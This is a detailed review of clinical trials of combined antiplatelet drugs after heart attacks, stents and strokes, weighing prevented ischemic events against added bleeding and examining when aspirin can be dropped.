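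Among the 518 patients with a previous stroke or warning stroke, those on prasugrel did worse than those on clopidogrel. Of those on prasugrel, 23.0% died or had a heart attack, stroke or major bleeding, compared with 16.0% of those on clopidogrel. Six patients on prasugrel had bleeding inside the skull, and none on clopidogrel did. Searching for subgroups after a trial ends often turns up false patterns, but this one is more believable because earlier stroke trials had already linked taking two antiplatelet drugs to bleeding in the brain.

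## The same two drugs in stable patients and after a stroke

CURE enrolled people within a day of an acute heart problem, when they were likely to have another event that clopidogrel could prevent. Later trials tested the same two drugs in people with stable disease, people who had already taken both for a year, and people who had just had a stroke. The results range from a clear benefit to a higher death rate. Much of the difference comes from how many preventable events the patients faced and how long they took the second drug.

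### CHARISMA and stable disease

*Clopidogrel and Aspirin versus Aspirin Alone for the Prevention of Atherothrombotic Events* (Bhatt, Fox and colleagues, 2006) reports the CHARISMA trial, which tested the combination in 15,603 people in 32 countries. About 12,150 had established vascular disease, such as an old heart attack, a stroke in the past five years or painful narrowing of the leg arteries. Another 3,284 qualified only because they had several risk factors, most often diabetes. People with a recent acute coronary syndrome could not join because they already had a reason to take clopidogrel. Everyone took low-dose aspirin, half also took 75 mg of clopidogrel a day, and the median follow-up was 28 months. As with CURE, the companies that sold clopidogrel paid for the trial.

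A heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death occurred in 6.8% of patients on both drugs and 7.3% of those on aspirin alone. The relative risk was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.05, so chance could easily explain the difference. The difference amounts to about 5 events per 1,000 patients over more than two years, compared with 21 per 1,000 over nine months in CURE. The clopidogrel group had 39 fewer nonfatal strokes and 9 fewer nonfatal heart attacks, but 9 more cardiovascular deaths.

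Bhatt and colleagues used the GUSTO definitions of bleeding. A severe bleed is one that kills, occurs inside the skull, or disrupts the circulation enough to need urgent treatment. A moderate bleed requires a transfusion but does none of those things. Severe bleeding rose from 1.3% to 1.7%, which could be chance, and moderate bleeding from 1.3% to 2.1%, which almost certainly wasn't. On a broader count of ischemic events that included hospital stays for chest pain, warning strokes and artery procedures, clopidogrel prevented 94 events, and Bhatt and colleagues set 93 additional moderate or severe bleeds against them. (The separate counts in their results add up to 89.)

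The patients' lower baseline risk explains only part of this disappointing result. About 3% of them had a main event each year, far fewer than in CURE. But if clopidogrel had still cut events by 20%, as in CURE, it would have prevented about 15 per 1,000 instead of 5. So the relative benefit also seems to have been smaller, although the two trials' confidence intervals overlap between 0.83 and 0.90. A plausible reason is that someone with a freshly broken plaque is mainly at risk from platelet-rich clots, while a stable patient's heart attacks, strokes and deaths have more varied causes. Bhatt and colleagues similarly suggest that the combination may work best in people whose plaques tend to break open.

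Among participants with established disease, 6.9% of those on both drugs had a main event, against 7.9% of those on aspirin alone, a relative risk of 0.88 that was only just statistically significant. Among those with risk factors alone, main events were more common with both drugs than with aspirin alone (6.6% against 5.5%), as were cardiovascular deaths (3.9% against 2.2%) and deaths from any cause (5.4% against 3.8%).

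Bhatt and colleagues urge caution about the apparent benefit, because it came from one of more than a dozen planned subgroup comparisons and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. The groups also overlapped, since about a tenth of the people classed as having only risk factors had in fact had a heart attack. The same doubts apply to the excess deaths, but they still advise doctors not to give the combination to people without established disease. That advice is sound even if the excess deaths were due to chance, because these patients had no visible benefit to weigh against the bleeding.

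The 3,096 participants with disease of the leg arteries were another subgroup that appeared to benefit. Gottsäter (2021), in *Antithrombotic Treatment in Lower Extremity Peripheral Arterial Disease*, reports that 2.3% of those on both drugs had a heart attack, compared with 3.7% of those on aspirin alone. More serious bleeding did not differ between the groups, but minor bleeding affected 34.4% with both drugs and 20.8% with aspirin alone. Gottsäter argues that doctors shouldn't base treatment on a favorable subgroup in a trial whose overall result was negative, and guidelines do not recommend the combination as routine for stable disease of the leg arteries.

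### Continuing beyond a year after a stent

People with a stent face the more specific danger of a clot inside it, which aspirin plus a P2Y12 inhibitor is very good at preventing. Doctors usually prescribe both drugs for up to 12 months after inserting a drug-eluting stent, which slowly releases a medicine to limit regrowth of tissue. Mauri, Kereiakes and colleagues (2014), in *Twelve or 30 months of dual antiplatelet therapy after drug-eluting stents*, tested a longer course in the DAPT trial. After a year on aspirin and either clopidogrel or prasugrel, 9,961 patients spent another 18 months on either the same two drugs or aspirin and a placebo.

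| Outcome between months 12 and 30 | Both drugs | Aspirin alone | Difference per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, heart attack or stroke | 4.3% | 5.9% | 16 fewer |
| Heart attack | 2.1% | 4.1% | 20 fewer |
| Clot in a stent | 0.4% | 1.4% | 10 fewer |
| Moderate or severe bleeding | 2.5% | 1.6% | 9 more |
| Death from any cause | 2.0% | 1.5% | 5 more |

The event rate on aspirin alone was about 4% a year, only a little higher than in CHARISMA. Yet the second drug lowered it by 29%, compared with 7% in CHARISMA, and roughly halved heart attacks. So the benefit of a second drug depends not only on baseline risk but also on what share of the events are of a kind the drug can prevent.

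The higher death rate is harder to interpret because it was only borderline statistically significant. The hazard ratio was 1.36, and its confidence interval started at exactly 1.00. NEJM Journal Watch notes that cardiovascular deaths did not differ significantly. But an excess of deaths is a serious warning sign for a treatment meant to prevent them, and 5 more deaths per 1,000 is a large harm compared with the benefit of 20 fewer heart attacks.

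Part of the benefit may also have come from delaying heart attacks and stent clots rather than preventing them. Both groups had more of these events in the three months after they stopped the second drug. The comparison by Mauri and colleagues included this rise for the aspirin group, which stopped at month 12, but ended just before the rise in the other group, which stopped at month 30. The benefit also seemed to depend on the stent. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the hazard ratio for ischemic events was 0.52 in people with older stents that release the drug paclitaxel, and 0.89 in people with newer ones that release everolimus.

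The benefit was larger relative to the harm in DAPT-MVD, a trial of 8,250 people in China with narrowings in more than one main heart artery. All had taken both drugs for a year after a stent without a major ischemic or bleeding event. Half then continued with aspirin and clopidogrel for one more year, and half took aspirin alone (Tian, Wang and Wang, 2026, *Extended Dual Antiplatelet Therapy for Multivessel Coronary Artery Disease*). Over three years, 5.8% of those who continued both drugs had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 6.8% of those on aspirin alone. Bleeding was no more common with both drugs, at 1.4% compared with 1.5%.

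The American College of Cardiology's *DAPT-MVD* (2026), a summary of the trial, adds that the benefit came largely from a 32% reduction in heart attacks, and mostly from unstented parts of the arteries. Tian and colleagues think that blocking the ADP receptor may stabilize fragile plaques there, which would let the benefit outlast the treatment. In an accompanying editorial, Kyung Woo Park and Jeehoon Kang doubt that the result applies elsewhere. Many people in China carry gene variants that make the liver slow to activate clopidogrel. This could explain the lack of extra bleeding, but it should also have made the benefit smaller.

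The low bleeding rate is puzzling. Tian and colleagues counted bleeds of type 2 or higher on the BARC scale, which runs from 0 to 5. Type 2 includes bleeds that merely need medical attention. A-CLOSE, a South Korean trial that used nearly the same definition, found such bleeds in 4.1% of people who took both drugs for two years. Either the Chinese patients were at unusually low risk of bleeding, or some of their bleeds went unrecorded.

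### A-CLOSE and the trouble with a combined total

A-CLOSE enrolled 3,203 people who had received a drug-eluting stent 12 months earlier and had at least one feature that put them at high risk of another event, such as diabetes, kidney disease or a stent in a difficult position. For the next 24 months, they took either clopidogrel with aspirin or clopidogrel alone. The trial therefore tested aspirin, whereas CURE, CHARISMA and the DAPT trial tested the P2Y12 inhibitor. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced the results in August.

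The main outcome combined benefit and harm. It counted patients who died or had a heart attack, a clot in the stent, a stroke, or a bleed of BARC type 2, 3 or 5. Clopidogrel alone was noninferior to the two drugs together on this outcome, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

| Outcome over 24 months | Both drugs | Clopidogrel alone | Difference per 1,000 with both drugs |
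|---|---|---|---|
| Any event in the combined total | 5.1% | 5.0% | 1 more |
| Death, heart attack, stent clot or stroke | 1.6% | 3.7% | 21 fewer |
| Death from any cause | 0.4% | 1.3% | 9 fewer |
| Bleeding of BARC type 2, 3 or 5 | 4.1% | 1.8% | 23 more |

Someone who read only the first row would conclude that it hardly matters which treatment a patient takes. In fact, both drugs more than halved the ischemic events and deaths, and more than doubled the bleeding. These are two large effects, and they almost cancel because the total counts a death and a nosebleed that needs a doctor as one event each. (The rows don't quite add up to the total, since some patients had an ischemic event and a bleed but count only once.)

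A different weighting would reverse the conclusion. If an ischemic event or death is as bad as two of these bleeds, preventing 21 of them is worth 42 bleeds, and taking both drugs is clearly better. The two strategies break even if an ischemic event or death is as bad as about 1.1 bleeds. Most patients would presumably consider a heart attack or death much worse than that, given how mild a type 2 bleed can be. The trial's principal investigator, Byeong-Keuk Kim, concluded that neither strategy is best for everyone and that doctors should decide with each patient. His conclusion is fairer than the one the noninferiority result alone would suggest.

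The size of the benefit in A-CLOSE warrants some skepticism. Aspirin alone prevents about one vascular event in five, but adding it to clopidogrel in this trial appeared to prevent more than half. Each group had around 1,600 people, so the percentages correspond to roughly 26 events on both drugs against 59 on clopidogrel alone, and about 6 deaths against 21. Results based on so few events often exaggerate an effect. The lower death rate also conflicts with the DAPT trial, in which people who stayed on both drugs died more often, though that trial compared them with people taking aspirin alone. A-CLOSE probably gives the right direction for ischemic events and bleeding, but an unreliable estimate of how much aspirin adds.

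### Long treatment after a stroke

The earlier MATCH trial also added aspirin to clopidogrel, in people who had recently had an ischemic stroke or a transient ischemic attack (TIA), a brief warning stroke that leaves no lasting damage. *Aspirin and clopidogrel compared with clopidogrel alone after recent ischaemic stroke* (2004) reports the results for its 7,599 patients, who all took clopidogrel and had at least one other vascular risk factor. Half also took 75 mg of aspirin a day for 18 months, and the other half took a placebo.

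Among patients on both drugs, 15.7% had an ischemic stroke or heart attack, died of a vascular cause, or returned to hospital with poor blood flow, compared with 16.7% on clopidogrel alone, a difference that chance could explain. Adding aspirin doubled the number of patients with life-threatening bleeds, from 49 (1.3%) to 96 (2.6%). Per 1,000 patients, aspirin prevented perhaps 10 vascular events, many of them less serious than a stroke, and caused 13 life-threatening bleeds, so it did more harm than good on any reasonable weighting. These patients were at high risk, since about 11% a year had one of the events the drugs were meant to prevent even on clopidogrel, so a high baseline risk does not guarantee a net benefit.

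The independence test from CURE also applies to these trials. If the drugs act independently, adding aspirin to clopidogrel should prevent about 19% of events, as aspirin does alone. If their benefits overlap completely, adding aspirin should prevent none, because clopidogrel is slightly more effective.

| Trial | Drug added | Predicted relative risk, independent | Observed (95% confidence interval) | Predicted relative risk, complete overlap |
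|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Clopidogrel | 0.74 | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.90) | 0.91 |
| CHARISMA | Clopidogrel | 0.74 | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05) | 0.91 |
| MATCH | Aspirin | 0.81 | 0.94 (0.84 to 1.05) | 1.00 |

In CHARISMA and MATCH, the observed benefit is close to what complete overlap predicts, and the confidence intervals exclude what independence predicts. The comparison is rough because MATCH counted returns to hospital, which the older aspirin trials did not, and about a fifth of patients in CHARISMA permanently stopped taking their study drug. A-CLOSE strongly suggests the opposite, with a relative risk of about 0.43 for adding aspirin. But the large trials together make it hard to believe that two drugs with different mechanisms add their full separate benefits wherever doctors use them. The second drug came closest to its full benefit in CURE, where acute clots were the main danger.

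SPS3 tested much longer treatment in 3,020 people who had had a lacunar stroke, a small stroke deep in the brain that mostly results from disease of the tiniest arteries. Everyone took 325 mg of aspirin a day, a higher dose than in MATCH or CHARISMA, and half also took clopidogrel. *Effects of clopidogrel added to aspirin in patients with recent lacunar stroke* (Benavente, Hart and colleagues, 2012) reports an average follow-up of 3.4 years.

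Each year, 2.5% of patients on both drugs had another stroke, compared with 2.7% on aspirin alone. Major hemorrhages were nearly twice as common on both drugs, at 2.1% a year compared with 1.1%. More people also died, 113 on both drugs compared with 77 on aspirin, a difference chance would rarely produce. Nguyen (2017), in *SPS3*, calculates that this is one additional death for every 44 people treated.

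Because the main outcome included strokes from bleeding as well as from clots, it could hide opposite effects, like the total in A-CLOSE. *Clopidogrel and Aspirin versus Aspirin Alone for Stroke Prevention* (Tan, Xiao and colleagues, 2015) lists 100 ischemic strokes and 21 hemorrhages inside the skull on both drugs, compared with 124 and 13 on aspirin alone. So clopidogrel may have prevented some strokes from clots in SPS3, but too few to make a meaningful difference.

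Fatal hemorrhages account for only 5 of the 36 additional deaths, so bleeding does not obviously explain the increase. Some of the other deaths may have followed bleeds that weakened patients without killing them directly, and some may be due to chance. There was no benefit to justify the risk.

The timing of treatment probably hurt the combination's results as much as the type of stroke did. According to Nguyen, the typical patient entered SPS3 about 62 days after their stroke. By then, the period when most second strokes happen had passed.

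### The first three weeks after a stroke

CHANCE and POINT started treatment within a day of the stroke. In CHANCE, patients took both drugs for only 21 days, then clopidogrel alone. Over 90 days, they had about 30% fewer strokes than patients on aspirin. Pan, Jing and colleagues later counted the ischemic strokes week by week in *Risks and benefits of clopidogrel–aspirin in minor stroke or TIA*.

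| Period | Aspirin alone | Aspirin and clopidogrel, then clopidogrel | Strokes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 223 | 145 | 78 |
| Week 2 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| Week 3 | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Rest of the 90 days | 45 | 34 | 11 |
| Total | 295 | 204 | 91 |

About 86% of the benefit came in the first seven days. Three quarters of the strokes on aspirin alone also happened in that week, so the second drug had little left to prevent afterward. After day 21, patients took either clopidogrel alone or aspirin alone, so the last 11 strokes are not evidence about the combination.

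POINT, published as *Clopidogrel and Aspirin in Acute Ischemic Stroke and High-Risk TIA* (Johnston, Easton and colleagues, 2018), tested the same pair outside China and for longer. It enrolled 4,881 patients. Those in the two-drug group started with 600 mg of clopidogrel, twice the dose in CHANCE, and took both drugs for the full 90 days. According to Vogt's summary for a medical news site, major ischemic events occurred in 5.0% of patients on both drugs and 6.5% of those on aspirin alone. Major hemorrhages occurred in 23 patients (0.9%) on both drugs and 10 (0.4%) on aspirin alone. The American College of Cardiology's *Platelet-Oriented Inhibition in New TIA and Minor Ischemic Stroke* (2018) reports that, per 1,000 patients, adding clopidogrel prevented 15 ischemic events and caused 5 major hemorrhages.

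The American Academy of Family Physicians notes that most of the benefit in POINT came in the first week or so, while the harms were spread fairly evenly over the 90 days. If the 5 additional hemorrhages per 1,000 occurred at a constant rate, about 1 of them happened in the first 21 days (5 × 21/90 = 1.2). Patients who stopped the second drug after 21 days would have kept nearly all of the benefit and avoided about three quarters of the additional hemorrhages.

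A pooled analysis of individual patient data from CHANCE and POINT supports stopping the combination early. The benefit was limited to the first 21 days, according to Healio's news report on the analysis, *DAPT may offer greatest benefit 21 days after minor stroke, TIA* (2019). Claiborne Johnston, who led POINT, told Healio that worry about hemorrhage should rarely stop a doctor from starting the combination but might affect how long the patient takes it.

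Comparisons across many trials agree, though less clearly. *Dual antiplatelet therapy use after non-cardioembolic ischemic stroke or transient ischemic attack* (Hlupeni, Arooj and colleagues, 2026) pooled 27 studies with 123,136 participants. The relative risk of another stroke was 0.73 with two drugs for up to 21 days, 0.82 for up to 90 days, and 0.91 for longer courses, where chance could explain the difference. Starting late also seemed to reduce the benefit, with a relative risk of 0.80 when treatment began within 24 hours and 0.92 after more than a week.

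These figures come from different trials, and the trials of short treatment tended to start early and enroll people with minor strokes, so the figures don't isolate the effect of time. An older analysis, *Efficacy and Safety of Adding Clopidogrel to Aspirin on Stroke Prevention* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2014), found nearly the same relative reduction in strokes from treatment of up to a month (24%) as from treatment of three months or more (19%). The weekly counts from CHANCE are better evidence because they follow the same patients. They show that the absolute benefit shrinks quickly, whether or not the relative benefit does.

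### How much the second drug adds to bleeding

Two recent meta-analyses of stroke patients give different figures for major bleeding. *Tailoring dual antiplatelet therapy for stroke prevention* (Alhawiti, Fouda and colleagues, 2025) pooled 30 randomized trials and found a relative risk of 1.10 (confidence interval 0.91 to 1.33), which does not establish an increase. Hlupeni and colleagues found a relative risk of 1.29 (1.00 to 1.66).

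The higher figure is probably nearer the truth for aspirin and clopidogrel. Alhawiti and colleagues combined several drug pairs, including some with cilostazol and dipyridamole, which inhibit platelets in other ways. Hlupeni and colleagues also mixed drug pairs, but found a relative risk of 1.51 for aspirin and clopidogrel specifically. Their overall relative risk rose from 1.29 to 1.37 when they left out observational studies, in which doctors may have avoided giving two drugs to people likely to bleed. They also excluded SPS3 because it covered only one type of stroke, and including it would presumably have raised the estimate further. *Comparison of Dual Antiplatelet Therapies for Minor, Nondisabling, Acute Ischemic Stroke* gives a hazard ratio of 2.03 for aspirin and clopidogrel in people with minor strokes, with a wide interval of 1.10 to 3.88.

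Alhawiti and colleagues did find more bleeding when treatment started within 12 hours (relative risk 2.32), but this is weak evidence that an early start causes bleeding. The figure and its confidence interval almost exactly match those of POINT, so the result very likely rests on that one trial, and POINT also gave a large first dose and continued both drugs for 90 days.

Researchers also disagree about whether the relative risk of bleeding grows with longer treatment. Chen and colleagues found a relative risk of 1.11 for courses of up to a month and 1.52 for courses of three months or more. Tan and colleagues counted bleeds of any severity outside the skull and found a relative risk of about 1.5 for both short and long treatment, while Hlupeni and colleagues found no clear trend. The short trials in Chen's analysis include one of nearly 46,000 people with heart attacks, which dominates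 the result and provides little evidence about stroke patients.

The absolute number of bleeds matters more to the patient, and it grows with time even if the relative risk stays constant. Major hemorrhages doubled in both trials, which meant 5 more per 1,000 patients over the three months of POINT and about 10 more per 1,000 every year in SPS3.

### Weighing a bleed against a clot

Deaths from any cause have not settled the balance of benefit and harm, though they would be the simplest measure because they need no weighting. Deaths were almost equal in CHARISMA (371 on both drugs and 374 on aspirin) and did not differ in MATCH. They were more common on both drugs in SPS3 and perhaps in the DAPT trial, and less common in A-CLOSE. Alhawiti and colleagues found a pooled relative risk of death of 1.01 in stroke patients. Most of these trials had too few deaths to reveal a modest effect, so doctors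 have to compare different kinds of nonfatal events.

One way to weigh bleeds against heart attacks is to compare how many patients die afterward. People who have had a heart attack or a major bleed die at higher rates over the following months than similar people who have had neither. The increase after the most serious bleeds is in the same range as after a heart attack, and it is often larger after bleeds inside the skull. It is much smaller after a bleed that only needs a doctor's attention. These comparisons can't show how many deaths the bleed itself caused, because frail people are more likely both to bleed and to die of something else, and because doctors often respond to a bleed by stopping the drugs that were preventing clots. Still, they are a good reason to treat a major bleed as more than a minor side effect and to give a mild one less weight than a heart attack.

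Suppose a second drug prevents 20% of ischemic events and causes 10 additional major bleeds per 1,000 patients in a year, whatever their risk. The table gives the weighted result for three hypothetical groups. The first has roughly the risk seen in CURE, and the second roughly that seen in CHARISMA.

| Yearly ischemic risk on one drug | Events prevented per 1,000 | Bleeds caused per 1,000 | Balance if one event equals one bleed | Balance if one event equals two bleeds |
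|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 24 | 10 | +14 | +38 |
| 3% | 6 | 10 | −4 | +2 |
| 1% | 2 | 10 | −8 | −6 |

With the same relative benefit, the drug helps the first group and harms the third under either weighting. For the middle group, the result depends on how bad a bleed is compared with an ischemic event. The break-even risk is the added risk of bleeding divided by the product of the relative reduction and the weight given to an ischemic event: 1% / (0.20 × 1) = 5% if the two are equally bad, or 2.5% if an ischemic event is twice as bad. A patient can also move down the table over time, since someone with a minor stroke may start far above the break-even risk and be below it a month later.

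CHARISMA and MATCH suggest that the relative benefit of a second drug varies among patients. The risk of bleeding varies too. Older people tend to have a high risk of both clots and bleeds, so a high risk of clots is by itself a poor guide to who should take two drugs.

The DAPT score tries to separate the two risks. Researchers built it from the DAPT trial's data for people who have completed a year of treatment after a stent. A patient gets one point for each of these:

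- smoking
- diabetes
- a heart attack at the time of the stent procedure
- an earlier heart attack or stent procedure
- a stent that releases paclitaxel
- a stent less than 3 mm wide

Heart failure or a very weak heartbeat adds two points, as does a stent in a vein graft from earlier bypass surgery. Patients aged 65 to 74 lose one point, and those 75 or older lose two. A total of 2 or more favors staying on both drugs. A 60-year-old smoker with diabetes and no other listed factors scores 2 and would continue, while a 76-year-old with the same history scores 0 and would stop.

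The score predicts who is likely to gain more than they lose on average, but it doesn't include how a particular patient feels about a stroke or a transfusion. It also reflects the stents used in the trial that produced it. The second drug seemed to do much less for people with everolimus stents than for those with paclitaxel stents, so a high score today may overstate the benefit for a patient with a modern stent.

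## Removing aspirin after a stent

Most of the trials so far gave a second drug to people already taking one. Cardiologists have also run trials in which patients take both aspirin and a P2Y12 inhibitor, then stop the aspirin. If aspirin was preventing clots that the P2Y12 inhibitor doesn't, those clots should appear after patients stop taking aspirin.

This experiment came late because aspirin was the established drug, and researchers tested each new P2Y12 inhibitor on top of it. The review *Anti-platelet drugs and their necessary interaction with endothelial mediators* notes that they kept doing so for two decades, even after much stronger P2Y12 inhibitors appeared. The trials therefore did not measure what aspirin added to the new drugs.

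### Overlap between the two drug routes

Laboratory studies from around 2010 gave doctors a reason to doubt that aspirin added much. *In the presence of strong P2Y12 receptor blockade* (Armstrong, Leadbeater and colleagues, 2011) describes the main experiment. The researchers treated platelets from healthy volunteers with aspirin, with the active form of prasugrel, with both, or with neither. They then added one of six substances that make platelets clump, testing each at six concentrations.

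One of the six, U46619, imitates thromboxane. Aspirin stops platelets from making thromboxane but not from responding to it, so it has no effect on U46619. A high concentration of prasugrel's active form cut the clumping U46619 caused by at least 95%. Prasugrel shouldn't have had much effect if the thromboxane and ADP routes were separate. Adding aspirin to prasugrel generally made no further difference, whichever substance the researchers used.

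Kirkby, Leadbeater and colleagues (2011) explain why in *Antiplatelet effects of aspirin vary with level of P2Y12 receptor blockade*. Thromboxane can start platelets clumping, but the clump becomes permanent only if the platelets also release ADP that acts on P2Y12. Platelets also need working P2Y12 receptors to make much thromboxane. When ticagrelor blocked about 90% of the response to ADP, it also abolished the thromboxane that platelets normally make in response to collagen.

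A strong P2Y12 inhibitor blocks the ADP route and most of the thromboxane route, while aspirin blocks only the thromboxane route. Aspirin should therefore add little for a patient already on a strong P2Y12 inhibitor, even though the inhibitor should add a lot for a patient on aspirin. Two AI safeguards can overlap in the same one-sided way, for example if a guard classifier catches everything a simple word filter catches and more.

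How much aspirin adds depends heavily on the strength of the P2Y12 inhibitor. Kirkby and colleagues repeated the experiment with lower concentrations of ticagrelor, which blocked roughly 5%, 10% or 50% of the response to ADP. At each concentration, aspirin did reduce the clumping caused by collagen and epinephrine (adrenaline). So aspirin should be more useful alongside clopidogrel, which works poorly in many patients, than alongside full doses of prasugrel or ticagrelor.

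Leadbeater, Kirkby and colleagues (2011), in *Aspirin has little additional anti-platelet effect in healthy volunteers receiving prasugrel*, then gave nine healthy men standard doses of prasugrel for three weeks, adding 75 mg of aspirin a day in the second week and 300 mg a day in the third. Prasugrel blocked more than 95% of P2Y12 activity in eight of the men but only about half in the ninth. Aspirin added to the antiplatelet effect only against the highest concentrations of collagen, epinephrine and a substance that mimics thrombin, and the higher dose of aspirin had no more effect than the lower one.

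The same laboratory group suspected that aspirin might even do harm in these circumstances. Blood vessel walls make prostacyclin, which makes platelets less active, and aspirin reduced its breakdown products in the men's urine. That is a reason to worry about aspirin, but not evidence that it causes heart attacks. We also can't learn much from nine healthy young men about a 65-year-old with a damaged artery, whose platelets may be exposed to a lot of collagen and thrombin at once.

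### Stopping aspirin after one to three months

TWILIGHT tested dropping aspirin in patients with a new drug-eluting stent who had a high risk of bleeding or of an ischemic event. Mehran and Baber (2019) report that 9,006 people first took ticagrelor and aspirin for three months. Of these, 7,119 had no serious complication in that time, kept taking their pills, and entered the comparison. They all continued ticagrelor for another year, half with aspirin and half with a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. AstraZeneca, which sells ticagrelor, paid for the trial.

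| Outcome over the next year | Ticagrelor and aspirin | Ticagrelor alone | Difference per 1,000 without aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, heart attack or stroke | 3.9% | 3.9% | None |
| Heart attack | 2.7% | 2.7% | None |
| Clot in a stent | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2 fewer |
| Bleeding of BARC type 2, 3 or 5 | 7.1% | 4.0% | 31 fewer |
| Bleeding of BARC type 3 or 5 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 10 fewer |

BARC type 3 bleeds are serious, such as those that require a transfusion or surgery, and type 5 bleeds are fatal. Stopping aspirin halved these bleeds and caused no visible increase in ischemic events. The only discouraging result was that 16 people had ischemic strokes without aspirin and 8 had them with it, but there were too few strokes to conclude much.

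The independence test can also be applied to removing a drug. Aspirin alone reduces vascular events to about 0.81 of their usual number. If it still has that full effect in people taking ticagrelor, stopping it should multiply their events by 1 / 0.81, or 1.23. If ticagrelor already prevents every event that aspirin would, the ratio should be 1. TWILIGHT found a hazard ratio of 0.99, with a confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.25. The best estimate is that aspirin added no protection, but the interval only just includes 1.23, so the trial could not rule out the full independent effect.

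A substudy of TWILIGHT, *Ticagrelor With or Without Aspirin in High-Risk Patients After PCI*, tested for the laboratory effect in blood from 42 patients. The researchers ran the blood through a device that imitates flow in an artery and measured the clots that formed. Platelets from patients who had stopped aspirin responded more to collagen and to arachidonic acid, the raw material for thromboxane, but the clots were about the same size with and without aspirin.

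Pooling the trials gives a more precise estimate. The American College of Cardiology's *Optimal Antiplatelet Therapy After PCI* (2024) summarizes an analysis of individual patient data on stopping aspirin and continuing ticagrelor. The analysis covered six trials and 24,407 patients, according to the medical education site PACE-CME, and about three quarters of the patients had an acute coronary syndrome. Patients stopped aspirin after a median of 78 days. Death, heart attack or stroke occurred in 2.8% of those who stopped and 3.3% of those who continued both drugs (hazard ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.06). That interval excludes 1.23, so aspirin almost certainly did not have its full independent effect in these patients. Bleeding fell from 2.1% to 0.9%. The advantage of stopping aspirin appeared only in patients with an acute coronary syndrome.

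TARGET-FIRST tested stopping aspirin earlier, after one month, in 1,942 relatively low-risk people who had just had a heart attack. Their doctors had opened every artery that needed it within a week, and they had then taken both drugs for a month without complications. The European Society of Cardiology's *Early aspirin discontinuation linked to benefits in low-risk patients with myocardial infarction* (2025) reports that taking a P2Y12 inhibitor alone was noninferior to staying on both drugs. Over the next 11 months, 2.10% of those on the inhibitor alone and 2.18% of those on both drugs died or had a heart attack, a stroke, a clot in the stent, or a bleed of BARC type 3 or 5.

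This is weaker evidence about clots than it sounds, because each group had only about 20 main events and the confidence interval allows for up to 12 more events per 1,000 patients without aspirin, an increase of more than half. Bleeds of type 2, 3 or 5 fell from 5.57% to 2.65%, but types 3 and 5 affected 0.7% of both groups, so the whole difference came from milder type 2 bleeds. Still, stopping aspirin is a reasonable choice for patients like these, since the plausible harm is small in absolute terms and they avoid about 29 bleeds per 1,000.

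The results for clopidogrel are less consistent. *Antithrombotic Strategies After Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* describes two trials, SMART-CHOICE and STOPDAPT-2, in which patients stopped aspirin after one to three months and continued mostly or entirely on clopidogrel. They had less major bleeding without an increase in ischemic events, but Mehran and Baber note that the trials were modest in size and enrolled people at fairly low risk. In STOPDAPT-2 ACS, whose patients all had an acute coronary syndrome, switching to clopidogrel alone after a month led to significantly more heart attacks than taking both drugs for a year, according to MedPath's trial registration *PRasugrEl Monotherapy Following prImary percUtaneous Coronary Intervention for ST-elevation Myocardial Infarction*. A-CLOSE also found more ischemic events on clopidogrel alone. This would be expected from Kirkby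 and colleagues' experiment, because clopidogrel often blocks P2Y12 only partially and aspirin can still add to its effect.

Direct evidence also suggests that aspirin is usually the right drug to drop. *Is Aspirin Still Indispensable After PCI* describes PANTHER, a pooled analysis that compared a P2Y12 inhibitor alone with aspirin alone in 24,325 patients over about two years. Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke occurred in 5.5% of patients on a P2Y12 inhibitor and 6.3% of those on aspirin, and major bleeding was similar. The hazard ratio of 0.88 is close to the 0.91 that CAPRIE found in 1996.

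### Leaving aspirin out from the start

Aspirin appears to add little to a strong P2Y12 inhibitor, so two recent trials tested whether patients could do without it even in the first weeks after a stent. The results of both trials weighed against omitting aspirin that early.

*Early Withdrawal of Aspirin after PCI in Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Guimarães, Franken and colleagues, 2025) reports on NEO-MINDSET, a trial of 3,410 people in Brazil who had an acute coronary syndrome and a new stent. Half of them stopped aspirin within four days of arriving in the hospital and took only prasugrel or ticagrelor for a year. The other half took one of those drugs with aspirin.

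PREMIUM omitted aspirin even before the procedure. It enrolled people in Japan with STEMI, the type of heart attack that raises the ST segment, which CURE had excluded. Half the patients took prasugrel alone for a year and half took it with aspirin. Patients and doctors knew who was taking aspirin, as in the previous trial. The prasugrel dose was low, at 20 mg initially and then 3.75 mg a day, compared with 60 mg and 10 mg in TRITON-TIMI 38. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced the results in August.

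| Outcome at 12 months | NEO-MINDSET, both drugs | NEO-MINDSET, no aspirin | PREMIUM, both drugs | PREMIUM, no aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main ischemic outcome | 93 (5.5%) | 119 (7.0%) | 94 (8.5%) | 124 (11.0%) |
| Clot in a stent | 4 (0.2%) | 12 (0.7%) | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Bleeding | 82 (4.9%) | 33 (2.0%) | 92 (8.4%) | 61 (5.6%) |

The main ischemic outcome in PREMIUM was death, heart attack or stroke. NEO-MINDSET also counted urgent repeat procedures on the same artery. The bleeding rows are not comparable because NEO-MINDSET included BARC type 2 bleeding, while PREMIUM counted only types 3 and 5.

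Neither trial showed that leaving out aspirin was noninferior. This doesn't establish that leaving it out was harmful, and the trials differ in how strongly they suggest harm. In NEO-MINDSET, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.6 fewer to 31 more events per 1,000 patients, so chance could just about explain the excess. In PREMIUM, the hazard ratio was 1.34, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.75, which is modest evidence of harm. Most of the excess was in heart attacks. HCPLive's *PREMIUM Trial* (2026) reports that these affected 2.9% of patients without aspirin and 1.3% of those with it.

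Leaving out aspirin reduced bleeding in both trials. In PREMIUM, it avoided about 28 major bleeds per 1,000 patients and added about 25 deaths, heart attacks or strokes. The strategies would be about even if the two kinds of harm were equally bad, but most patients would probably consider the second kind worse on average because it includes deaths from any cause, so taking both drugs looks better. Bleeding is still a serious problem, though, and bleeding from the gut made up a substantial share of the major bleeds with both drugs, even though about 90% of those patients were taking a medicine to protect the stomach.

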